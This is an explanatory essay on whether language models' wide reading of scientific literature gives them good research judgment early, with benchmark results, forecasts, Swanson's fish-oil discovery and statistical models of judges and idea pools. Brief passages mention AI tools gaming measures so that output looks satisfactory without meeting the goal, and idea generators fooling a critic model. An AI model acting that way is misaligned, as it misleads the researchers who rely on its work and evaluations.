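# Does wide knowledge of the literature give AI good research judgment early?

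## Research judgment, execution and what a model knows of the literature

Research judgment, which researchers often call research taste, is the ability to choose well where no quick check exists, above all when choosing which question to pursue. AI researchers now study it because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, do a good deal of the other work of research, including writing code, running experiments and drafting papers. Many people who forecast AI progress expect judgment to be the last research skill these systems acquire. Others think it could come early, because a language model learns from far more scientific literature than anyone could read in a lifetime, and because a judgment takes a single step, unlike a long project. Critics reply that wide reading gives a model the average opinion of a field but no discernment.

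### Choosing a project and carrying it out

A researcher makes open-ended decisions throughout a project. She picks the problem, then decides which odd result deserves a closer look, which experiment would separate two explanations, and when to give up. She can't tell at the time whether she chose right, so she relies on intuition, a working theory of her field and a sense of which open questions matter. She develops these slowly because feedback on such decisions comes slowly. She can learn from an experiment within hours or days that she was wrong, but it may take months or years to learn whether the project was worth starting, and she sees few such outcomes in a career.

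That difference in feedback is a good reason to divide research judgment into strategic judgment (choosing the problem or direction) and tactical judgment (choosing the next experiment or method once the problem is settled). Published definitions usually combine the two. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as choosing what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but tests only the experimental part. Every model in that benchmark gets the same research problem. The model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent (the same one for all models) runs them and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Models do better the less computing time they need to match an expert's result. The best of 20 models beat the expert baseline, but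 this result concerns only tactical judgment.

A model can be better at research execution than at research judgment. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly didn't choose better questions.

Execution means carrying a chosen project through: the code, the experiments, the analysis and the write-up. NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* reports an example from the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz of how much better AI can be at execution than at judgment. Claude, Anthropic's language model, reproduced results from one of his papers in about 20 minutes, where the coding had taken him weeks. Claude also produced a mathematically precise model in ecology that experts at first found unremarkable,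 and a specialist had to reframe the question into one that might be worth asking. The two skills overlap in places, since deciding whether to believe a surprising result is part of analysis and also takes judgment.

### The standard view: judgment comes last

The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) has built the standard view into a quantitative model of AI progress. In the model's first stage, AI systems take over all of an AI project's coding. In the second, they match the best human researcher in research taste, which the group defines as setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Only then can AI systems do all of AI research without people. An earlier forecast, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, makes the same distinction. It defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that implements experiments superbly but need not come up with ideas or set priorities.

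Still, two of the forecasters behind that definition expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company. So the careful version of the standard view allows that AI may have a fair amount of judgment by the time it takes over coding. It expects the improvement from middling judgment to the best to come last.

Reports from the AI companies are consistent with this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how its employees' responsibilities change with experience. Newcomers carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced people design the approach to a given goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. By Anthropic's account, Claude matches or beats skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing goals. OpenAI's *Research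 acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text that its coding agents produce.

That last figure is weak evidence about planning ability. Stating a decision takes far fewer words than writing a program, so planning would be a small fraction of the output even for an agent that planned very well. Researchers may also prefer to make the decisions they are accountable for themselves.

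The better argument for the standard view concerns data. To improve at choosing experiments, a system must see the outcomes of many more of them, learn more from each one, or deliberate longer to make up for weak instincts. Seeing many more outcomes is practical only when experiments are already easy to run, so judgment gained this way almost necessarily comes after execution. The record of other people's research is a possible shortcut. If a model can learn from it what a scientist learns from experience, judgment need not come after execution. Anthropic leaves the question open and allows that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire.

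Whether AI becomes good at execution or judgment first matters for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some plans for aligning very capable AI rely on systems of roughly human ability to do much of that research first. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building an automated researcher. Baig, Joren and Benton argue in *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgment about AI safety proposals, that people may need to automate safety research to keep pace with the risks. If execution comes first, people choose the questions and machines do the work in bulk, but machines that develop judgment early could end up steering the research into how to control them.

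### Two ways of having the literature

The dispute is about three tasks: judging whether an idea is new, knowing which approaches have already failed, and deciding which of several proposals most deserves the effort. Knowledge of the literature should help with some of these more than others. Judging novelty is almost entirely a matter of recall. An earlier failure helps a newcomer only if somebody wrote it down. Ranking proposals requires weighing their importance against their odds of success, and papers seldom spell out that reasoning.

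Baig and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how many disagreements about research proposals reading alone could settle. They had AI safety researchers score proposals, recorded pairs of them discussing their differences, and used a language model to classify the causes. In 9% of the disagreements, one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work. Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, accounted for 23%, and different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty for 21%. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal. AI safety is a young field with a small literature, so ignorance of prior work may matter more in older fields, and wide reading might also improve empirical expectations. But the figures suggest that two judges who had both read everything would still disagree about a lot.

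A model can draw on the literature in two ways. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until they predict text well, and some of what that text contained can be recovered afterwards. With retrieval, a search tool instead fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the text the model works from.

A model's weights hold common knowledge well but rare knowledge badly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) established this by counting, for each of a set of factual questions, the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count, and the link was causal, not just a correlation. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions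 with little support in the training data.

Models have improved a lot since 2022, so that estimate shouldn't be taken to describe today's models, but the pattern has persisted. *CoLoTa* (2025) lists several studies in which models memorised rare facts less well than common ones. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, still treat the loss and distortion of rare knowledge as a current problem, one that the usual evaluations tend to hide. Much of this work concerns trivia questions. Extending it to scientific papers is an inference, though a natural one, because a paper that few others cite or discuss is like a rare fact. If the inference holds, it would weaken the claim that breadth brings judgment, because breadth would be most useful for obscure papers, which human experts are also likely to have missed. The weights also contain nothing from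 after the training cutoff.

Retrieval fixes part of this. The 2022 paper found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how often the training data covered a topic, and a search can reach an article from last week. But the results depend on the query. A search may never find earlier work that goes by another name in another field, because whoever writes the query has to suspect that the work exists. A search also returns a handful of documents for one question, which is different from an impression formed from a whole literature.

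Training data and search indexes both lack most of what researchers never publish, such as abandoned projects, failed runs and the doubts colleagues share over lunch. Experienced researchers draw on this knowledge when they advise against a project.

### How to read a score

In most tests of research judgment, a judge sees two items, such as two proposals, and picks the better one. Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge's choice matches a reference, such as an expert's preference or a later citation count. Random guessing gives 50%. Any fault in the reference is also a fault in the measure, so a judge who predicts citations well may only be good at recognizing fashionable topics.

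When a model is tested against expert opinion, its score is usually compared with the human agreement rate, which is how often one expert's choice matches another's. That rate can be low. Ten researchers scored the 135 proposals that Baig and colleagues had generated with a language model, and at first one researcher's preference matched a colleague's only 53% of the time. A model that matched such preferences 55% of the time would agree with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, though its score would look useless without that comparison.

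It helps to translate pairwise accuracy into a correlation, the more familiar measure of how closely two sets of scores move together (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one). If the judge's scores and the reference scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then on pairs drawn at random the pairwise accuracy p is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock (2001), in *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions*, give a short proof of the equivalent statement 2p − 1 = (2/π) arcsin r, a relation whose history goes back to the nineteenth century. The idea is geometric. Take two items and look at the gap between them, once in the judge's scores and once in the reference scores. The judge is right when both gaps have the same sign. After rescaling, the reference gap is a standard normal variable W, and the judge's gap is V cos φ + W sin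 φ, where V is a second, independent standard normal variable and sin φ = r. The point (V, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both gaps are positive when that direction falls within an arc of width π/2 + φ, out of a full circle of 2π. Both are negative equally often. Doubling the share gives (π/2 + φ)/π, which is the formula.

A correlation of 0.35 therefore yields a pairwise accuracy of 61%. To go the other way, use r = sin(π(p − 1/2)):

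| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Share of variance (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 2% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 77% | 0.75 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

Scores near the bottom of the scale are misleading. A judge who is right 60% of the time accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the reference, while one who is right 77% of the time accounts for more than half.

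The formula also shows how a model can exceed the human agreement rate. Suppose two experts perceive the same underlying merit, each with independent errors of the same size, and agree on 70% of pairs. A judge who made no errors would then agree with each of them on about 78%. A model that only matches the human rate may therefore still have room to improve. Small samples also make scores imprecise. With 92 independent pairs, the size of the final *TASTE* benchmark, a score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

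A bigger problem is that benchmark designers often drop close calls because nobody knows the right answer to them. Anthropic says its researchers looked for cases where humans agree. When Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement with colleagues outside the discussion rose from 53% to 68%. For pairs of proposals that answered different prompts, also requiring a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale raised agreement from 64% to 79%. On the finished benchmark, human experts score 77% and the best model scores 60%.

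Pairs with wide gaps are easier for any judge. Under the same normal assumptions, a judge with a correlation of 0.35 scores 61% on random pairs, and the same judge scores about 71% on the third of pairs with the widest gaps. The table's correlations of 0.75 for a score of 77% and 0.31 for 60% are therefore too high for scores on filtered pairs. Comparing a model with experts on the same pairs is safer, though the experts may still have an advantage because human confidence determined which pairs were kept.

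## The case that wide knowledge brings good judgment early

The case that wide knowledge brings good judgment early draws on economics, library science and simple probability. Parts of it predate language models, and few people defend all of it. It starts from the fact that any one person can learn only a small part of the literature.

### Why people specialise

Researchers must learn what their predecessors found before they can add to it, and each generation leaves the next one more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). A researcher can study for longer, which leaves less of her career for research, or learn a narrower field, which makes her depend on colleagues for the rest.

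Jones looked for signs of longer study and narrower specialization in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Age at first patent rose by about two-thirds of a year per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next. He also compared fields, using the number of earlier patents behind each new one as a measure of depth. Deeper fields had larger teams and narrower specialists, but inventors got their first patent at about 29 in almost every field. People in deeper fields apparently learn a smaller part of their field rather than study for longer.

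Jones explained this with a mathematical model. An innovator needs (bD)^ε of education to acquire expertise of breadth b in a field of depth D, where ε is a positive constant. If the depth doubles and she studies no more than before, her breadth must halve. In the model, she then has fewer ideas, because Jones assumed that people who know more facts, theories and methods can combine them in more ways.

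Part of the burden arises because everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns slowly from others. Training a language model is expensive, but a company pays for it once and can then run many copies with the same knowledge of every field. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, concludes that AI "basically busts right through this wall." That slightly overstates the case, because a model's weights hold rarely mentioned facts poorly, but no person comes close to the same coverage.

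But Jones was modelling how often people have ideas, not how well they choose among them, so the step from breadth to judgment needs a separate argument. His account of the microprocessor suggests one. Ted Hoff had the original idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. That knowledge came from Federico Faggin. People who can't build something will also struggle to estimate how hard it would be to build, so specialists will misjudge projects that depend on other specialities. An AI with knowledge of all three men's fields would have less trouble, though how much less is hard to say.

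A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures group's forecast, argues that taste, a learned sense of which experiments will be informative, loses value as research moves into areas where the old lessons no longer hold. He says people acquire it by observing experiments, either directly or through textbooks and conversations with experts. Reading everything might give a model a lot of taste at first, but it wouldn't keep that taste up to date as research moved on.

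This objection weakens any claim of lasting superiority more than it weakens the claim that good judgment comes early, which requires only the knowledge a model starts with. But if that knowledge loses its value quickly, the model will judge well on familiar problems and badly at the frontier, where good judgment is most useful. This may be a particular problem in machine learning, where results from small models and datasets don't always hold for larger ones.

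### Conclusions that nobody has drawn

Some useful conclusions go unnoticed because their premises are in articles that different people read. Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, published the classic example in 1986, when he connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers constrict.

In this example, A is fish oil, C is Raynaud's syndrome, and the middle term, B, is a set of properties of the blood and blood vessels. Articles about Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have viscous blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that constricted too readily. Articles about fish oil reported that it reduced viscosity, clumping and constriction. Since these properties seem to play a part in Raynaud's, fish oil might help people who have it. The two literatures didn't interact, and Swanson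 (1989) noted in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* that nobody had proposed the idea before.

The inference could have been wrong, because viscous blood might be a result of Raynaud's and not a cause, or the effect of fish oil might be too small to matter. Testing it required a trial, which DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients to daily capsules of fish oil or olive oil, then cooled their hands and timed how long it took for blood flow to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not in those with the secondary form.

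Swanson took an early report of the trial as support for his method. The trial does offer some support, but it was small. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, cold no longer brought on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The researchers report p = 0.05 for that difference. Fisher's exact test, which is commonly used for counts this small, gives about 0.12 even in its more lenient one-sided form.

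Still, reading led someone outside medicine to a question worth a clinical trial. His strategic judgment came from breadth and did not require the ability to treat patients or run experiments. Mathematics has similar cases. A reader whom Smith quotes points to Fermat's Last Theorem, where Gerhard Frey saw that a counterexample would produce a curve that an existing conjecture ruled out. That observation connected two distant parts of mathematics, and Andrew Wiles then did the difficult work of the proof.

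A language model seems well suited to finding such connections, even where two fields have different names for the same idea. A theoretical physicist also quoted by Smith asks GPT whether a concept exists in other disciplines and gets a list of fields with the name each one uses. AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős often combined an obscure technique with another published result. However, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked why models with such wide knowledge haven't made more discoveries by connecting facts.

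Most A-B-C chains produce bad hypotheses, and this drawback of Swanson's method gets worse as a model's knowledge widens. Suppose a disease has five known features and 200 substances affect each of them. That makes up to 1,000 chains, and a model that knows the literature on a hundred diseases could list 100,000. Swanson chose to write about one that looked promising. A model that knows more of the literature can form more good hypotheses, but it also has many more bad ones to reject, and the A-B-C logic gives no way to tell them apart.

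### One decision and two hundred steps

A project can fail at any of its steps, but choosing a question is a single decision. Suppose a project has 200 steps, each dependent on the one before, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If it can't recover from an error, its chance of finishing is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The same model would make a single decision correctly 99% of the time. On this reasoning, a model could be an excellent judge of projects even if it fails to finish most of the ones it attempts.

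Experts seem to make some judgments in one step. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how experienced mathematicians form an impression of a proof from its "smell" well before they check the individual steps. Some of the warning signs are in print; the paper mentions a list by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson of ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong. A model trained to predict text may be good at picking up such patterns.

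An AI that learns judgment from the literature may also pick up the wrong cues. The smell test, which judges a proof by its appearance, works because mathematicians with poor intuition usually write proofs with visible problems. Klowden and Tao point out that AI-generated mathematics can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes, so a judge who relies on appearance will do worse as more of the proposals come from machines.

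The bigger problem with the calculation is the assumption that the model can't recover from errors. Programmers rerun failed tests and scientists repeat odd measurements. Suppose that the model catches and repairs a share c of its errors before they do harm. The chance of finishing the project becomes (1 − 0.01(1 − c))²⁰⁰:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 200 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
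| Half | 37% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

These figures are calculated from assumed numbers, not measured. They show that repairing errors matters about as much as avoiding them. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9%.

The calculation also treats errors as independent, but they probably cluster in difficult projects. If a model makes no errors in half of its projects and gets each step right 98% of the time in the rest, its average reliability is still 99% per step. But it completes about 51% of projects, even if it never recovers from an error.

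Mathematical proof is a good place to look for failures of this kind, since one false step can ruin a long argument. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that AI tools tended either to solve a problem outright or to fail, and were very bad at making partial progress that they could build on. That roughly fits the pessimistic calculation. But Tao later reported, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), on the second round of First Proof, an independent test that used ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the ten, expert referees passed at least one AI solution. Four AI systems took part, so each problem had several chances, and the result doesn't show how reliable any one system is. But it suggests that long chains of reasoning are no longer the barrier that the calculation implies.

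Being able to recover from mistakes also helps execution much more than it helps judgment. Execution takes longer than choosing a question, but it offers many more chances to correct course, because feedback on the choice of question comes so slowly. The length of a project is therefore a weaker reason than it appears to expect good judgment before good execution.

The arithmetic also gives no reason to think that the single step is reliable. The 99% was an assumption, and the best model on the *TASTE* benchmark picks the better of two proposals only 60% of the time. A defender of the view can reply that a judgment can be right despite small errors. A model that slightly overrates a proposal's importance and slightly underrates its difficulty will often still rank it correctly, whereas a slightly wrong line of code may stop a program from running. This argument is better than the one about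 counting steps, and it holds unless the model misses something decisive, such as that someone has already done the work.

### A weak judge with many ideas

A judge who is right 60% of the time can still be useful if there are plenty of ideas to choose from. Suppose that each idea has a true quality Q and that the judge gives it a score S. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and let them follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Then

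Q = rS + √(1 − r²) ε

where ε is random error that has nothing to do with the score. Now pick the idea with the highest score out of n. The error averages to zero, so the expected quality of the chosen idea is r × E[max of n], where E[max of n] is the expected highest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. That value is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

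A judge with r = 0.35 picks the better of two randomly drawn ideas 61% of the time. If this judge chooses the top-scored of ten ideas, the gain over choosing at random is about 0.54 standard deviations. Choosing from a hundred gains about 0.88, enough to move from an average idea to one better than about 81% of the pool. A much stronger judge, with r = 0.75, would gain 0.87 by choosing from five ideas, so the weaker judge can do as well by reading a hundred proposals when the stronger one only has time for five.

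The best argument for this view may be that models can produce and read huge numbers of proposals. In his interview with Patel, Tao says that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless. He says that in systematic tests on Erdős problems, AI tools succeeded on perhaps 1% or 2% of attempts, but people could run them on hundreds of problems and then pick out the successes. At 1%, one attempt on each of 600 open problems would solve about six. When attempts take so little effort, it matters less which problem people try first.

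Mathematicians can tell which ideas work because they can check a proof. Most research ideas can't be checked that way before someone does the work, and Tao told Patel that evaluating ideas has become the bottleneck. He also often found that following an AI's suggestions for filling a gap in an argument wasted more time than it saved.

The formula also makes several assumptions that favour the weak judge. It treats the ideas as independent, but a hundred proposals from one model may be variations on ten, which would make the gain closer to 0.54 than to 0.88. It also takes the average quality of the pool as given, but if a machine's ideas are on average half a standard deviation worse than a person's, choosing the best of ten barely makes up the difference. Returns also diminish, and going from a hundred ideas to a thousand adds only about 0.26. The commenter who described taste as a stock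 also expects the benefit of choosing among many experiment designs to fall off sharply, though he isn't sure.

The most important assumption is that the judge's errors don't get larger among the ideas with the highest scores. The formula allows for ordinary luck, which is why the gain is only 35% of what a perfect judge would get, but it leaves out systematic flaws such as a weakness for confident writing or fashionable topics. When a judge with such a flaw selects from a large pool, the winner is likely to be whichever idea benefits most from it. Tao discusses the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He thinks AI tools are especially likely to cause this problem, because they optimise for output that appears satisfactory and are unusually good at finding ways to do well on a measure without achieving what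 it is meant to track.

A small flaw in the judge can reverse the benefit of a large pool. Suppose one idea in a hundred is only average in quality but always gets the judge's top score. A pool of n ideas has probability 0.99ⁿ of containing no such idea, in which case the gain is the usual one, and otherwise the gain is zero.

| Ideas judged | r = 0.75 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.35, with 1% of ideas fooling the judge |
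|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.13 | 0.00 |

With this flaw, the weak judge does best with a pool of about twenty ideas and gets steadily worse as the pool grows. If the ideas that fool the judge are worse than average, large pools do actual harm. The remedy is to have the judge make a shortlist and someone with different weaknesses choose from it. This keeps much of the benefit of a large pool, but someone else then makes the final decision.

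### How far its supporters go

Another commenter on the AI Futures model makes the boldest claim about how good AI models already are. When a reader called for experiments on research taste, the commenter replied that some arguably already existed, citing three studies of machine-generated ideas and of predicting research results. The commenter concluded that AI models from about a year earlier, roughly 2024, were already about as good as a PhD student at a top institution, if not better.

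That claim covers only machine learning research, and only models with "reasonable scaffolding/fine-tuning", meaning supporting software or extra training. If a model judges well only after training on which past ideas succeeded, its judgment may come more from that training than from wide reading. A good PhD student's judgment is also some way below that of the senior researchers who set a laboratory's direction. The claim would still matter if true, because in the AI Futures model, the better an AI's taste is when it takes over coding, the less time it needs to match the best human researchers.

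Smith fully accepts the claim about breadth. He calls today's AI superintelligent because it combines roughly human-level reasoning with a computer's memory and speed, and can take in a whole scientific literature in minutes. But he doesn't argue that this reading improves taste. He thinks people may already be close to the best possible at forming intuitions from sparse data, so AI might never get much better than humans at judgment. In his view, a model would choose problems about as well as a fairly smart person who had read everything. That might be enough to make it useful early, but Smith expects the biggest gains to come from memory and speed.

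Tao's position is more divided. He told Patel that AI systems "excel at breadth", while human experts excel at depth. He would like to see moderately competent AIs map out whole new fields, make the easy observations and identify the difficult areas for human experts to work on. Identifying those areas already takes some judgment.

OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), the company's account of his views, makes a similar division. It describes Tao using models to scan known methods, connect a problem to the right literature and report which approach looks most promising. That last task is tactical judgment, and wide knowledge helps with it. But he finds the models less useful for deep original ideas, and he expects that as routine problem-solving gets easier, choosing the right problem will become one of the scarce skills.

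## The case that wide knowledge brings only average judgment

Critics agree that language models have wider knowledge of the literature than anyone alive, but doubt that this helps much in choosing what to work on. They argue that a model trained on researchers' writing learns what researchers typically think, and that the best choices often differ from that. For a few years, they could also point out that models had discovered nothing despite this knowledge.

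### The discoveries that didn't come

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that had memorised almost all of human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice links between causes and symptoms and spot a cure. Swanson used this kind of inference to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

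Amodei said he didn't really have an answer. His best guess was that discovery takes both wide knowledge and fairly high skill, and that models had the knowledge but not quite enough skill. The economist Alex Tabarrok joked at the time that models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them. He was less sure by February 2025, when he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* that Patel had still heard no good answer.

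In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern suggests that models lack two abilities that human researchers have. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own thoughts. Gwern compares this to amnesia and says he knows of no one with amnesia who produced a major new idea. A model also works only when someone gives it a task, whereas a person keeps thinking in the background and sometimes finds a connection without looking for it.

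Gwern proposes a "daydreaming" loop to supply the background thinking. A program draws two random concepts from a store of facts, and a generator model looks for a non-obvious link between them, such as a shared problem or a testable hypothesis. A critic model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results that score well go back into the store, where later rounds can combine them with other concepts, so drawing two at a time is enough.

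The loop is expensive because most pairs of facts produce no useful idea. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, and a system that examined a thousand pairs a second would need 16 years to try them all. Gwern calls this expense a "daydreaming tax". He guesses, from a loose comparison with the human brain, that it could be as much as 20 times the cost of ordinary use, and he doubts that many customers would pay that for an occasional insight.

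If Gwern is right, the lack of discoveries was weak evidence of poor judgment, because a model could have good taste and still find nothing if it never looked. But his loop depends on the critic's research judgment. Gwern expects the critic to judge ideas well enough because recognizing a good idea is usually easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one up. He also worries that the generator will find ideas that merely fool the critic, and a weak judge faces the same danger when choosing from a large pool of proposals.

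In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes trying to build such a loop with mid-2025 models. The models tended to produce vague links. Given touch screens and the underground networks of fungi, a model might suggest a touch screen that "leverages" the network, without describing what that would look like. Results improved when Goedecke restricted the concepts to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem. He often couldn't tell whether an idea was any good until he switched to a problem he knew well, and then the valuable ones were obvious. The loop did produce a few promising ideas that were new to him.

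So a person chose the problem and did the final judging. Goedecke's account is one programmer's report on a prototype, with no measurements, and the models are now old. *ReMIND* (2026) describes an academic system with a similar cycle of generating loosely, judging and then refining. But Goedecke's experience suggests that the critic is at least as hard to get right as the generator.

The premise of Patel's question no longer holds, at least in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in 2025 mathematicians began using AI to find and prove new results. As of April 2026, none was a major breakthrough, but some were comparable to discoveries in professional journals. Patel himself said in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast conversation with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson that AI could now make discoveries by connecting existing ideas. They discussed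 an AI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in geometry, and a problem of Erdős's about sets of whole numbers that was solved with a method from probability theory.

These results count against part of Gwern's explanation. Models still have fixed weights when people use them, so fixed weights can't have been an absolute barrier. The results fit Amodei's guess better. Models already had very wide knowledge in 2023, but the discoveries came only as their reasoning improved, so breadth wasn't enough, though it may have been necessary.

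People had also already posed these problems, and a proof could show whether the connection worked. Sanderson contrasts this with the Langlands program, in which mathematicians look for links between distant areas before they know which problems the links will solve. He expects AI to help a lot there. But it's hard to score a connection that doesn't settle a known problem, and he thinks people will still have to say which kinds of connection they want.

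### Learning the typical view

Sanderson also suggests that a model might know two fields and fail to connect them because it writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a fruitful link between distant fields is, almost by definition, unlikely to come next. Later training on people's ratings may narrow the range of answers further. Goedecke filled his prompts with poetry and stray facts, hoping for looser associations, but the models answered much as before. He suspects that their training as assistants had taught them to ignore the extra material. When he repeatedly asked for a random fact, he got the same few.

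Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Einstein AI model*. He describes himself as a straight-A student who could predict his teachers' exam questions but became a mediocre researcher, struggling to invent anything that wasn't in a book or to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building the same sort of student. They want "overly compliant helpers" and test them on hard questions with known answers, while science advances when someone like Copernicus rejects what all the textbooks say. Fortune (2025) quotes him making the related point that in discovery, people usually want the most interesting output, not the most likely one.

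Wolf is right about the tests. According to Anthropic (2026), the organisers of First Proof, the independent test of AI on unpublished mathematics, similarly concede that most modern research consists of working out what the question is. Wolf would like to take a recent discovery that a model hasn't seen and find out whether the model starts asking the right questions, though he admits this is difficult when models train on nearly everything.

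Wolf's broader argument is less convincing. The people who were right to reject the textbooks became famous, but many others who rejected them were wrong, so a model that challenged its training data more often wouldn't necessarily judge better. Good judgment also doesn't usually require overturning accepted theory. Wolf himself puts the number of true paradigm shifts at one or two a year, and most researchers would welcome an adviser who could reliably pick the better of two ordinary projects. One of his own examples even favours breadth. He praises the scientists who used CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, to edit genes, but they did it by seeing that something known in one field could meet a need in another.

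Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that the problem is the concepts a model learns from. In the nineteenth century, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found they were more common on low ground. He blamed foul air that collected there, but the low districts were also close to the contaminated Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records might have predicted very well which neighbourhoods would suffer next, but it couldn't have found the cause, because Farr had organised his data around air.

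A language model, however, can draw on more than one man's records. John Snow had already argued in print that cholera spread through water, so a model trained on everything published by then would have encountered both theories. But a model that had learned the typical view of 1850 would probably have given Snow's minority opinion less weight than Farr's. Asimov Press also notes that Darwin borrowed ideas from geology and economics, which suggests that wide reading can help someone escape the assumptions of a single field.

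In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) explains why some models might get past the typical view. Companies have traditionally trained models using human judgment as the standard of correctness. The resulting models, which he calls "knowledge-sharing", can answer questions up to the limit of human expertise but, with some exceptions, not beyond it. More recently, companies have trained models against reality, by rewarding programs that run faster or answers that a computer can verify. These "knowledge-creating" models can go beyond what people know.

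Cunningham's distinction partly supports Wolf's case, because there is no quick way to check whether a question was worth asking. A developer who wants to train a model's judgment has to rely on reviewers' scores, citations and other verdicts, which are again mostly human opinion. But Cunningham doesn't think a knowledge-sharing model is merely average. In his illustration, three people each have a speciality, and the model matches the best of them at every task. If that's how models work, a research adviser could combine a chemist's view of the chemistry with a statistician's view of the statistics, which no single expert could do.

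In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke also rejects the stronger claim that models can only reshuffle their training data. He argues that people, too, get ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced, so the same reasoning would show that people can't have new ideas either.

### Averages and copies

Even a model that gave only the average opinion of a field could judge better than most of the people in it. Suppose that k judges score an idea, and that each score is the idea's true merit plus an error. Scale the errors so that each has a variance of 1, and let the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

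(k + k(k − 1)ρ)/k² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Adding judges shrinks the second term, which comes from mistakes the judges make separately, but does not change ρ, which comes from mistakes they share.

The table shows how this affects pairwise accuracy if each judge alone picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time, assuming that merit and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other.

| Judges averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
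|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 75% | 66% | 62% |
| 100 | 90% | 67% | 62% |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten experts' judgments is right 66% of the time. A model with "average judgment" in the sense of reproducing that average would be more accurate than each of the ten, and than an average researcher. Only an exceptional judge, such as one who is right 70% of the time alone, would do better.

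A model may not get this benefit. Researchers read and copy one another, so a thousand papers in favour of an approach aren't a thousand independent opinions. Fashionable approaches also attract more papers. And a single answer from a model may be closer to one opinion drawn from the field than to the field's average opinion.

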